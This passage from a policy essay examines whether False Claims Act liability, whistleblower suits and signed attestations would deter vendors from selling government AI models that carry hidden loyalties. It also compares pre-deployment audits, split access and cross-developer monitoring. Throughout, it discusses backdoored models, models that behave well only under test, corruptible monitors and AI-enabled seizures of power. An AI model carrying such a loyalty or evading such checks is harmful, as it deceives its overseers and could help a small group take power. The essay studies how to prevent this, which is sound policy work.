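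The SolarWinds case was civil and ended without a finding that anyone had lied. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the allegations but let narrow fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures proceed against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped the remaining claims on November 20, 2025, and can't bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to its "discretion", so the dismissal is weak evidence about the merits of those claims. The court's ruling is more informative, because the claims that survived it concerned particular statements rather than Brown's general responsibility for security.

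Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, an executive who had the power to prevent certain food and drug offences can be guilty of them without knowing about them. The fraud statutes contain no such rule. A head of training who honestly didn't notice what the engineer in version A was doing might be fired but wouldn't be guilty of fraud.

### Who pays, and who vouches for the signer

Executives may not have to pay from their own pockets, because companies often agree to cover their officers' legal costs, settlements and judgments (called indemnity), though an engineer may have no such agreement. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally allows indemnity for officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they weren't acting against the company's interests. The company can also pay an officer's legal bills in advance if the officer promises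 to repay them on turning out not to qualify.

Insurance for directors and officers usually excludes deliberate fraud, but many policies apply the exclusion only after a final court decision. Because most FCA cases settle, an insurer might pay for an executive who lied. The government could reduce this problem by making individuals pay part of a settlement themselves and give up any right to reimbursement. Neither indemnity nor insurance protects individuals from prison after a criminal conviction.

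Signers also protect themselves with *sub-certificates*, in which subordinates vouch in writing for the parts of a statement they know about. An official who holds credible certificates from the heads of training, data and security has good evidence of honestly believing the statement. The certificates are much less useful if the official has heard contrary warnings, as Hillmer allegedly had, or knows that the subordinates sign without checking.

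Sub-certificates could help the government more in version A, where the one person who knew about the loyalty signed nothing. Suppose every engineer who can change the final training data must certify, "I made no change outside the approved process, and I know of no undisclosed modification." The form should state that the company will rely on it in its attestation to the government. A guilty engineer would then have to confess, refuse to sign, or lie in writing. If the engineer lied, prosecutors would have much better evidence that he or she knowingly caused the company's false statement.

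### Will honest people still sign?

The main objection to personal liability is that it may deter people who are acting honestly. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. K&L Gates tells contractors to assume that their internal compliance documents may become central evidence. The fear has some basis, since the evidence in Hillmer's case includes an outside firm's report and her company's own spreadsheets of missing controls.

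This would be especially harmful for AI, because an engineer's note about a strange result may be the only early sign of a hidden loyalty. If a careful official refused to sign, the company could also find someone less careful who would, and the agency would learn less from that signature than from the refusal.

But written records also protect honest people. An official who wrote "we haven't tested for hidden loyalties" and listed that gap in the attestation has disclosed it. The note becomes damaging only if the official instead signs a statement that the company has tested for them. Keeping no records is risky too, because the signer then has little evidence that the statement was more than a guess.

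The government can weaken the objection by asking only for statements an honest person can make, leaving space to list exceptions, and not automatically rejecting vendors that list them. The contract should also require the company to keep records of test results and staff warnings, so that keeping fewer records would itself breach the contract. An honest official would then have little reason to refuse to sign, though some still will, because even an innocent person can spend years under investigation.

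## Who would discover a false attestation, and who would sue?

A false attestation can lead to damages or prison only if someone discovers it and takes the evidence to the government. In most FCA cases that person is a relator, who sues on the government's behalf. Fewer people would know about a hidden loyalty than about a missing security plan, so there would be fewer potential relators. The government might also be reluctant to pursue a case over a loyalty that favoured its own officials.

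### How a relator brings a case

A relator's complaint stays secret (under seal) while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. A judge can extend the initial 60-day period, and investigations often take years. A vendor can't quietly pay a relator to drop the case, because the court and the Attorney General must consent in writing to a dismissal, according to the statute in OpenJurist's *31 USC 3730*.

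Only the first relator to file can sue over a particular fraud. As Doyle explains, a relator also generally can't sue over facts that are already public, unless they were an original source of those facts. A researcher who finds a loyalty by testing a commercial model would therefore be wise to tell the government before publishing.

A successful relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't, according to PolicyRisk. If a court treated the whole price of the hypothetical contract as lost, the relator would receive between $16.3 million and $32.7 million. If it awarded only penalties on the 36 invoices, the share would be between about $77,000 and $309,000. Because the reward is a share of the recovery, exposing a dangerous model that an agency bought for $1 might pay very little. A senior AI engineer may also own company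 shares worth more than any likely reward.

The FCA protects employees who try to stop violations. If an employer punishes them for it, they can get their jobs back, twice their lost pay and compensation for other harm. Employees can miss out on this protection, as Brook Jackson did in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). She worked for about two weeks at a company running three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and the company dismissed her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The trial court rejected her retaliation claim because she hadn't adequately alleged that the FCA protected her actions or that the company knew she was doing something protected. The Fifth Circuit upheld that result in November 2026.

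An engineer who tells a manager only that some training data looks odd could have the same problem. The engineer would be safer writing that the data may make the company's statement to the government false.

### How much enforcement begins with relators

Relators filed 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened 401 investigations itself, so relators started about three-quarters of new matters. Relators' suits, including ones from earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

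TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* reports that $2.29 billion of this came from cases the government had declined to join. Much of that sum is from judgments still on appeal, which helps explain why relators were awarded only about $330 million. The latest figure for fiscal year 2026 is from April, when the Justice Department said relators had already filed more than 780 suits.

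Many relators aren't insiders, however. According to Husch Blackwell's *2026 Mid-Year FCA Update* (2026), companies that search public data for signs of fraud have filed more than 45 percent of relator suits since fiscal year 2024. They can spot a business that seems to have been ineligible for a pandemic loan, but they can't learn from public payment records what an engineer put into a model's training data. Exposing a hidden loyalty would almost certainly take an insider or someone who had tested the model.

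### Who could sue over the hypothetical model?

Dozens of people can notice a security gap. If a company has no security plan, its IT staff, auditors and any newly hired manager who asks for the plan may find out, and the chance of exposure grows for as long as the gap remains. An alteration known to only three people is less likely to come out, because all three either chose to take part or were chosen for their apparent loyalty, and nobody else needs to learn about it once training ends.

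In version A of the hypothetical contract, the most likely relator is a colleague who reads the altered data, a security analyst who investigates an unexplained change, or an outside auditor. In version B, it might be a conspirator who changes their mind or falls out with the others. In version C, it could be one of the employees who approved the training examples that favour the chief executive.

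Suspicion may not be enough for a lawsuit. Courts require a relator to describe a fraud in detail, including who made the false statement and when. An employee who saw 2,000 strange examples but doesn't know what they were for might not be able to do that. The relator must also know what the vendor told the government, but engineers may never see the contract. An agency could fix the second problem by requiring the vendor to show its attestation to everyone who worked on training, along with instructions for reporting concerns to the agency's inspector general.

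### Confidentiality agreements, secrets and accomplices

AI companies commonly have staff sign confidentiality agreements. Since 2017, federal acquisition rules have barred contractors from using such agreements to stop employees from lawfully reporting fraud to government investigators. Courts often refuse to enforce the agreements against a relator who took only documents relevant to the fraud.

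But a relator who takes too much can be liable for breach of contract. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's contract claim against a relator who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of its files. An engineer who copies the log entries for 40 suspicious changes is much less exposed to such a claim than one who takes the model's weights.

Suing over a classified contract is harder. Filing under seal doesn't permit an employee to show secrets to a lawyer who lacks a security clearance, so the employee may have to start with a cleared official, such as an inspector general. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court. Nira Schwartz, an engineer, sued the defence contractor TRW, accusing it of faking test results for a missile-defence sensor. The government invoked the privilege, and the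 court dismissed her suit. A suit over a loyalty in a targeting model could also be dismissed, even if the relator was right.

Someone who took part in the fraud can still be a relator. A judge may reduce or deny the share of a person who planned it, and anyone convicted for their part in it must be dismissed from the case and gets no share. An employee who only followed the chief executive's orders could therefore collect a full share, but the chief executive probably couldn't. Filing doesn't give a participant immunity from prosecution, so one who fears charges would also need to negotiate with prosecutors.

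### The constitutional challenge to private suits

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes. The defendants argued that the Constitution doesn't allow private people, called relators, to sue for the government. On September 30, 2024, Judge Mizelle of the federal court in Florida agreed and dismissed the case. She held that relators are "officers of the United States", so the Appointments Clause requires the government to appoint them. Mizelle has now struck down the provisions that allow these suits twice, and no other judge has done so, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

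The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed her on September 1, 2026. In the opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), the court reasoned that an officer must hold a continuing position, whereas a relator's role lasts for one case, pays only if that case succeeds, and can't pass to a successor.

The court left two other arguments for Mizelle to consider first. One is that the Constitution vests all executive power in the President, so a private person can't exercise any of it. The other is that the President must "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed and can't do so without enough control over relators. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) notes that control dominated the oral argument but played almost no part in the decision.

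Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes two more appeals that raise the issue. The Third Circuit heard the drug company Janssen's appeal in March 2026 and then sent the parties to mediation. The other appeal, by a Texas medical practice, is before the Fifth Circuit. Mintz's *Qui Tam Quandaries* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit upheld private suits in 2001, but that two of its judges have recently expressed doubts and one of them, Judge Ho, has suggested that the court revisit the question.

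The Supreme Court declined another case on the subject in May 2026. Three justices, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett, have said there are substantial arguments against private suits, and the Court needs four votes to accept a case. At the start of December 2026, relators could apparently still sue throughout the country, but the Eleventh Circuit's unanimous ruling may make their position look more secure than it was.

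If the Supreme Court ended private suits, the government could still open its own cases, as it did with LOGZONE. Employees could still send it tips, but they would lose their share of the recovery and their right to pursue cases the government declined. Congress could pay for tips instead, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does, but officials would still choose which ones to pursue. The current administration would also lose a source of cases, since its settlements with Deloitte and Lockheed Martin over diversity programmes began with private whistleblowers, according to Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role*.

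### How the government can end a private suit

The government already has a lot of control over relators. It can take over a case at the start, or later if it shows good cause. It can then settle despite the relator's objections if a judge finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable.

The government can also have the case dismissed. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can do this even if it initially declined to join the case, as long as it intervenes first. The relator must have an opportunity for a hearing, but the judge owes the government's view "substantial deference" and should grant the request in "all but the most exceptional cases".

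Jackson also accused Pfizer of giving regulators manipulated trial data. The government declined to join her suit, and she pursued it herself. The government later intervened to end it, arguing that her claims were weak, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in the same November decision, in which Willett wrote that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

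This control helps defend private suits against the constitutional challenge, because a President who can end a suit still has considerable power over it. But it also means a relator can't force a case against a vendor the administration wants to protect. If an agency depended on a secretly loyal model, officials could argue that a trial would disrupt military operations, and a judge would probably defer to them.

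### When the loyalty favours the executive branch

The government has the weakest incentive to investigate when the model serves the people who decide whether to do so. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the executive branch has good reason to catch a model that is loyal to its developer or a foreign state, but not one that is loyal to the executive itself. Every government body now able to evaluate advanced models belongs to that branch. Developers also depend on the branch for contracts, chip export licences, antitrust decisions and security approvals.

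Officials might not have to ask for a loyalty. The essay argues that companies learn to anticipate what a regulator wants, and that the access an evaluator needs to check a model also gives the evaluator a chance to shape it. The FCA would be a poor remedy here, because there might be no order for a relator to find.

The essay's precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Two courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs weren't entitled to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The episode shows that officials use their influence over technology companies, but it doesn't show that any have sought a hidden loyalty.

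The Justice Department's new fraud division makes the concern more pressing. Its head takes referrals directly from the White House, according to Husch Blackwell. In July, Gibson Dunn reported that lawyers were still waiting to hear whether the division would take over FCA enforcement.

The think tank proposes an evaluator that reports to Congress, either within GAO or in a new body. It would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use and would publish its results where possible. In the meantime, independent researchers could test commercial models, which congressional offices already use. Developers might welcome this, according to the essay, because they could truthfully tell an official that any backdoor would be detected.

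That last claim is too optimistic, since current audits miss many hidden behaviours. The evaluator would need the weights and training data, not just the ability to query the model. It would also need access to any special version on classified systems, because finding no problems in the commercial model would reveal little about a modified military one. A congressional majority from the President's party might not want to fund the work.

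The evaluator couldn't sue, either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that GAO's head can't exercise executive power, because Congress can remove that official. Publishing a finding might even block a private lawsuit, because the FCA counts GAO reports as public disclosures. If the Justice Department didn't object, a court could dismiss a suit by a relator who had relied on the report. Congress should exempt the evaluator's reports from the public-disclosure rule.

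### Who else could act?

Defenders of the present system can point to several other checks, the most immediate of which is judges. *Polansky* leaves them some room to refuse a dismissal, and evidence that an official wanted to suppress a case about their own conduct might well be exceptional enough to justify refusal. But the relator would need that evidence, and can't sue a senior executive official over information the government already had.

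Inspectors general investigate fraud inside agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. They could look into a suspicious model without the Justice Department's approval. But the President can remove them, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

Many states have their own false claims laws, and Gibson Dunn reports that several moved to expand them in 2026. A state that bought the same model could sue over its own losses, and the President couldn't order the case dismissed. State suits wouldn't help with a model sold only to the Pentagon.

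A later administration could also bring the case. The dismissal of Jackson's suit doesn't prevent the government from suing over the same claims. If the hypothetical vendor sent its first invoice in January 2027, a new administration taking office in January 2029 would have at least four years to sue over it. This check works only if power changes hands normally and the evidence survives.

A friendly administration could also weaken it by settling for a token sum and releasing the vendor from further claims. If no relator had sued, the Justice Department could do this without a judge reviewing whether the terms were fair. An employee who discovers a loyalty therefore has reason to file even if the current administration seems certain to oppose the case, because officials would then have to explain any settlement or dismissal to a court.

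## Does later liability deter a group that seeks power?

Relators, prosecutors and judges act only after a vendor has made a false attestation, but the prospect of facing them can still deter some vendors from lying. There is good evidence that this works on people who want money. It works less well on people who plant a loyalty in an AI model to take power, but they often need help from others who have less to gain and so may be easier to deter.

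### Deterring people who want money

Economists usually start from a model that Gary Becker published in 1968, reprinted in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). In this model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

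Here p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, Y is the income from the offence, and U is how much the offender values each outcome. The threat of punishment deters someone who cares only about the average financial result if p × f is larger than Y.

Suppose the vendor in the hypothetical contract would profit by $9 million from lying. If a court ordered it to pay $108.5 million, lying would lose money on average once the chance of having to pay exceeded about 8 percent. But if the court found that the loyalty reduced the model's value by only 5 percent, the vendor would pay at most $6.4 million, so it would still profit from lying even if it were certain to lose the case.

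Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs the government almost nothing. If offenders don't mind risk, under Becker's model the government should therefore catch a few of them and fine those few heavily. What the offender owns limits this approach. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a person with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one. Similarly, an engineer with $2 million in savings would treat a $109 million judgment as a $2 million one. Shavell's model concerns accidents, but the same limit applies to deliberate harm.

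Research on ordinary crime also suggests that the chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the punishment. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, relies on five studies he considers convincing. In one, a randomised trial, the threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. In another, Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence were arrested only about 20 percent less often than a comparable group. Much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia had no apparent effect. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, likewise concludes that how certain people think punishment is matters most, and adds that deterrence is a costly way to achieve small improvements. Executives may plan more carefully than the people in these studies, so they might respond more to a severe penalty.

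The most direct evidence on the FCA comes from health care. Leder-Luis (*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, 2023) studied several successful whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare fraud and estimates that $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) questions his statistical method, which compares spending with control groups from different time periods and so gives the researcher an extra choice to make, but accepts the conclusion because the estimated gains are so large compared with the costs. Leder-Luis studied only successful cases, so the average FCA lawsuit probably deters less.

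Evidence on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of ways to deter it. Neither laws nor punishments had a significant effect on companies when used alone. Regulation did, though not consistently, and combinations of measures worked best. Deterrence may work better for Medicare billing because billing leaves clear records, and because a hospital that reads about another hospital's settlement can see exactly which practice to stop. A hidden loyalty would not leave such clear records, and a settlement over one would not show other companies exactly what to stop.

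### When success brings immunity

A person who gets away with ordinary fraud can still go to prison years later, because the invoices remain on file and an auditor or former colleague may expose the fraud. A group that uses a secretly loyal model to take control of the government may also gain control of the prosecutors and courts that would punish it, so it might face punishment only if it fails.

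If q is the group's chance of success, d is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it after a failure, and S is the size of the sanction, the expected punishment is:

(1 − q) × d × S

If a group has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and thereby escaping the courts, and a 50 percent chance of being punished if it fails, its overall chance of punishment is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. A group that could not escape the courts even by succeeding would face a 50 percent chance.

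The group also has to consider the prize it would win, V, measured on the same scale as the sanction. If there are no other downsides, the group gains on average by going ahead when q × V is larger than (1 − q) × d × S. The table shows how large the prize must be for some illustrative values.

| Chance of success (q) | Chance of punishment after failure (d) | Overall chance of punishment | Prize needed to make the attempt worthwhile |
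|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 35% | 1.2 times the sanction |
| 30% | 90% | 63% | 2.1 times the sanction |
| 5% | 50% | 47.5% | 9.5 times the sanction |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | One-third of the sanction |

Better enforcement helps deter a group that seeks power, but reducing its chance of success helps much more, because success brings both the prize and immunity from punishment. Raising the chance of punishment after failure from 50 to 90 percent nearly doubles the prize needed to make the attempt worthwhile, while cutting the chance of success from 30 to 5 percent multiplies it by about eight.

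Even 50 percent may be a generous estimate of d. Nagin describes punishment as the result of a chain of events, each dependent on the one before. Here, someone has to notice the loyalty, report it, persuade the government to act and produce enough proof. The overall chance would be about 50 percent if each step had an 84 percent chance of following the previous one, but only about 6 percent if each had a 50 percent chance. It could be lower still if the loyalty served officials who already influence the Justice Department.

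The formula exaggerates the problem in other cases. A loyalty that steers contracts towards the chief executive's friends could succeed without giving anyone control of a court, so the group would still face punishment afterwards. Even a group that took over the government might later lose power and be punished. If the chance of that were 20 percent, the overall chance of punishment in the first row would rise from 35 to 41 percent.

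The people planning the attempt will also act on their own estimates, which may be wrong. If they believe they have a 60 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of punishment after failure, they will estimate their risk of punishment at 8 percent, when it may really be 35 percent. A more accurate estimate doesn't always change behaviour either. One of Nagin's five studies found that young American men thought they were more likely to go to jail for car theft once they were old enough for adult courts, but it found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

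### A prize that money can't measure

Becker's model defines the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so it can include the satisfaction of ruling a country. In principle, the government could deter a person who wants power by making the sanction large enough, but FCA damages depend on what the agency paid for the AI model, not on how much the offender values power. Prison is a better deterrent because a rich person can't replace lost freedom, but it also has an upper limit. Someone who values power far above their own freedom might accept a 35 percent chance of life in prison.

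The people making the decision may not pay the judgment themselves. If a chief executive owns 10 percent of the company, a $109 million judgment against it costs that person about $10.9 million, or less if others at fault contribute. A salaried engineer who owns no shares loses nothing directly. Personal liability narrows this gap only if the government also sues or prosecutes the individuals.

Profit-seekers, whom the FCA deters best, may be the least likely to plant a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of leading threats because stealing a model or demanding a ransom would pay better for less effort. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. A foreign intelligence service may worry about sanctions or retaliation, but it has little reason to fear an American fraud lawsuit. These rankings are two researchers'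 judgments, not counts of real attacks. A company might still plant a loyalty for money, for example to make a government model recommend its own products.

Once a group has begun to seek power, liability could even make it more determined. People who have already signed false statements can't undo them, so taking power may become their best way to avoid prison. An accomplice who has second thoughts needs to believe that reporting the plan is safer than continuing. A relator's reward helps, but filing a qui tam suit doesn't give the relator immunity from prosecution. Prosecutors could reduce the problem by announcing in advance that they will be lenient with the first participant who comes forward before the model enters service.

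### How liability can still help

Liability can influence people around the group even if it can't influence the leader. The company is usually the easiest to influence, because most of its managers and shareholders want profit. Shavell recommends extending liability to parties who can control the person causing harm and have assets to lose. An AI developer that employs a disloyal engineer fits that description.

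Suppose a company sees a 2 percent chance that an engineer will plant a loyalty and that the government will later prove the company was reckless. If a court would treat the whole contract price as lost, the expected cost is about $2.2 million, so controls that cost $1 million and removed that risk would be worth buying. If the court would put the loss at only 5 percent of the price, the expected cost would be less than $130,000, and the controls would cost more than they saved. For a model sold at $1 per agency, the FCA gives the developer almost no financial reason to buy the controls.

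The FCA's state-of-mind requirement strengthens an honest company's incentive to take care. Shavell found that liability gives people a sharper incentive when proper care lets them avoid it completely than when care only makes an accident less likely. An honest company is in the first position under the FCA, because good controls are strong evidence that it wasn't reckless. However, the Act requires a company only to avoid recklessness, which it can do with controls that a determined engineer could still get around.

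Insurance can strengthen or weaken this incentive. An insurer that can observe a developer's precautions can charge less for better ones. If it can't, Shavell's model predicts that the insured party will take less care. His example is an insurer that can't tell how well an electricity company trains its nuclear plant operators. An insurer would have a similar problem with a developer's training systems unless it hired someone to inspect them.

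Accomplices are also easier to deter than leaders. If the plan succeeds, the chief executive may gain enormous power, while an employee who approved some training data may get only a promotion. If it fails, both could go to prison. In the first row of the table, the attempt is worthwhile only if the prize outweighs the sanction, and a promotion hardly does. A skilled AI engineer also has a well-paid, legal career to lose. In Becker's model, better legal alternatives make crime less attractive, and Nagin notes that a person can lose their social and economic standing through an arrest alone.

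Punishment can prevent another attempt even if the threat of it does not deter the leader. Suppose the leader always tries again after an unpunished failure, with the same 30 percent chance of success on each attempt and 50 percent chance of punishment after each failure. The leader would eventually succeed 46 percent of the time. If the chance of punishment after each failure rose to 90 percent, the leader would eventually succeed 32 percent of the time. Signed attestations and preserved training records could help raise the chance of punishment because they make it easier to prove who lied after the first attempt.

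### How many accomplices would a plot need?

Every accomplice is also someone who might report the plan. If n accomplices each have an independent chance r of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each accomplice has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the group, the chance of exposure is 40 percent with ten accomplices and 14 percent with three. If rewards and legal protection doubled each person's chance to 10 percent, those figures would rise to 65 percent and 27 percent. A group of three would still be less likely to be exposed with these measures than a group of ten without them.

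Early exposure also reduces the group's chance of success. Suppose the plan would work half the time if nobody reported it and would always fail if somebody did. The chance of success would be 43 percent with three accomplices and 30 percent with ten.

Real accomplices don't decide independently whether to report. A leader will choose people who seem loyal, which lowers each person's chance of reporting. They may also share beliefs, fears and loyalties, so either several report the plan or nobody does. If all ten would always make the same choice, the chance of exposure would be only 5 percent, the same as with one accomplice.

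In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could greatly reduce the number of people needed to seize power. Even dictators needed soldiers to use force and officials to run the government, and an attempt to seize power failed if enough of them refused. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of this work instead. They identify three main dangers: AI workforces that are openly loyal to a head of state or company leader, secret loyalties that others can't easily detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

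If they are right, liability would deter the group much less. The group would have fewer accomplices who might fear prison or want a reward, and an AI model has no savings or career to lose. The same change could begin inside the developer. Banerjee and Aarne note that AI companies already use models to write code and that many want to automate AI research. As companies automate this work, fewer employees may read the training data or understand a change to it, so fewer could become witnesses.

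The argument depends on how completely AI can replace people. A model that writes convincing briefings can't arrest a judge. Most soldiers and police officers are still human, so an attempt that relied on them would give many people a chance to refuse. But a secretly loyal model could be useful to the group long before AI can run an army. For example, it could plant weaknesses in military software or pass its loyalty on to later models while the group waits for a better opportunity. Very few people might know about the plan during those years.

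AI could also make a plot harder to carry out. An honest model might refuse to help, or alert a human when someone asks it to hide a change from auditors. A secret loyalty could remove that obstacle, which is a good reason to check models before they replace the people who might have refused.

### The three versions compared

In version A of the hypothetical contract, the engineer has no accomplices inside the company who could report the plan. The threat of prison might deter an engineer with a grudge, but a foreign agent could leave the country before anyone found the loyalty. Liability is more useful here for its effect on the company. The company gains nothing from the engineer's plan, and the risk of treble damages gives it a reason to watch its staff.

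Deterrence is most likely to work in Version B, because several senior people know about the loyalty, the signer risks prison, and some of the group may expect only a small share of any power they win. A conspirator who starts to doubt the plan can also seek a deal with prosecutors. Even so, a plan known to only three people would probably stay secret.

Version C is the hardest to deter. The chief executive has the most to gain and can interfere with the company's efforts to police itself. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The company's fear of damages matters little if the culprit is the person who would have to act on it. Liability then works mainly through subordinates, who may not realise they are helping and so have nothing to report. Attestations can help a little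 by prompting subordinates to ask, before they sign, what unusual training examples are for.

### Stopping the loyalty before deployment

Later liability is meant to make a loyalty less attractive by adding a possible punishment, while safeguards that act before deployment are meant to make it less likely to work. If the group can win immunity, these safeguards have a large advantage because they don't depend on courts that the group may later control.

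Split access is the simplest example. If two people must approve every change to the training data, the engineer in version A can no longer act alone and must recruit a colleague, deceive one, or rely on one to miss the problem. A developer can split knowledge too, by dividing its data filters among several teams so that no attacker learns how all of them work, but Banerjee and Aarne note that this concentrates power in the few people who do know. It could also leave most employees unable to recognise a suspicious change.

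Independent testing before deployment can help even if it misses many loyalties. If an audit caught 58 percent of them, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and no detected loyalty entered service, a 30 percent chance of success would fall to about 13 percent. With a 50 percent chance of punishment after failure, the prize would have to be worth 3.5 times the sanction to justify the attempt, up from 1.2 times. Doubling the sanction instead would raise that threshold to only 2.3 times the original sanction.

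A worse audit that caught only 22 percent, the average for the hardest type of model in *AuditBench*, would raise the necessary prize to just 1.6 times the sanction. Doubling the sanction would then deter more in theory, but it might deter less in practice, because Nagin's evidence suggests that lengthening an already long sentence has little effect.

An agency can also limit what a disloyal model could achieve. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models while they work, restricting them to narrow tasks and running them on isolated systems. They also suggest buying from several developers and using the models to check one another. If each of two models had an independent 5 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that both had one would be 0.25 percent. That chance would be higher if both had been trained on the same poisoned text from the public web. The monitoring software should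 also come from a different developer, because someone who can corrupt a model may be able to corrupt a monitor from the same developer.

These safeguards can also fail, for instance if a model behaves well only while it is being tested. In Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the corporate scandals that Banerjee and Aarne cite, software in diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Outside researchers measured much higher emissions on the road, and Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in an American settlement. The legal risk hadn't stopped a profit-seeking company from cheating, and the official tests hadn't caught it, but independent tests under realistic conditions did. An AI model is harder to test this way, because there may be no simple measurement that reveals a loyalty.

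Safeguards also cost money, and many slow the developer's work. Banerjee and Aarne expect this friction to discourage companies from adopting them. Liability can help overcome that reluctance in companies that want to keep their profits. A manager tempted to claim falsely that the company used the required safeguards may only want to meet a deadline, so the threat of punishment is much more likely to deter that manager than a group that seeks power.

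That incentive is weakest when the chief executive is the culprit, so the government needs some safeguards that the chief executive can't disable and that work even if he or she doesn't fear legal consequences. Examples are an assessor chosen by the agency and a second supplier kept ready.
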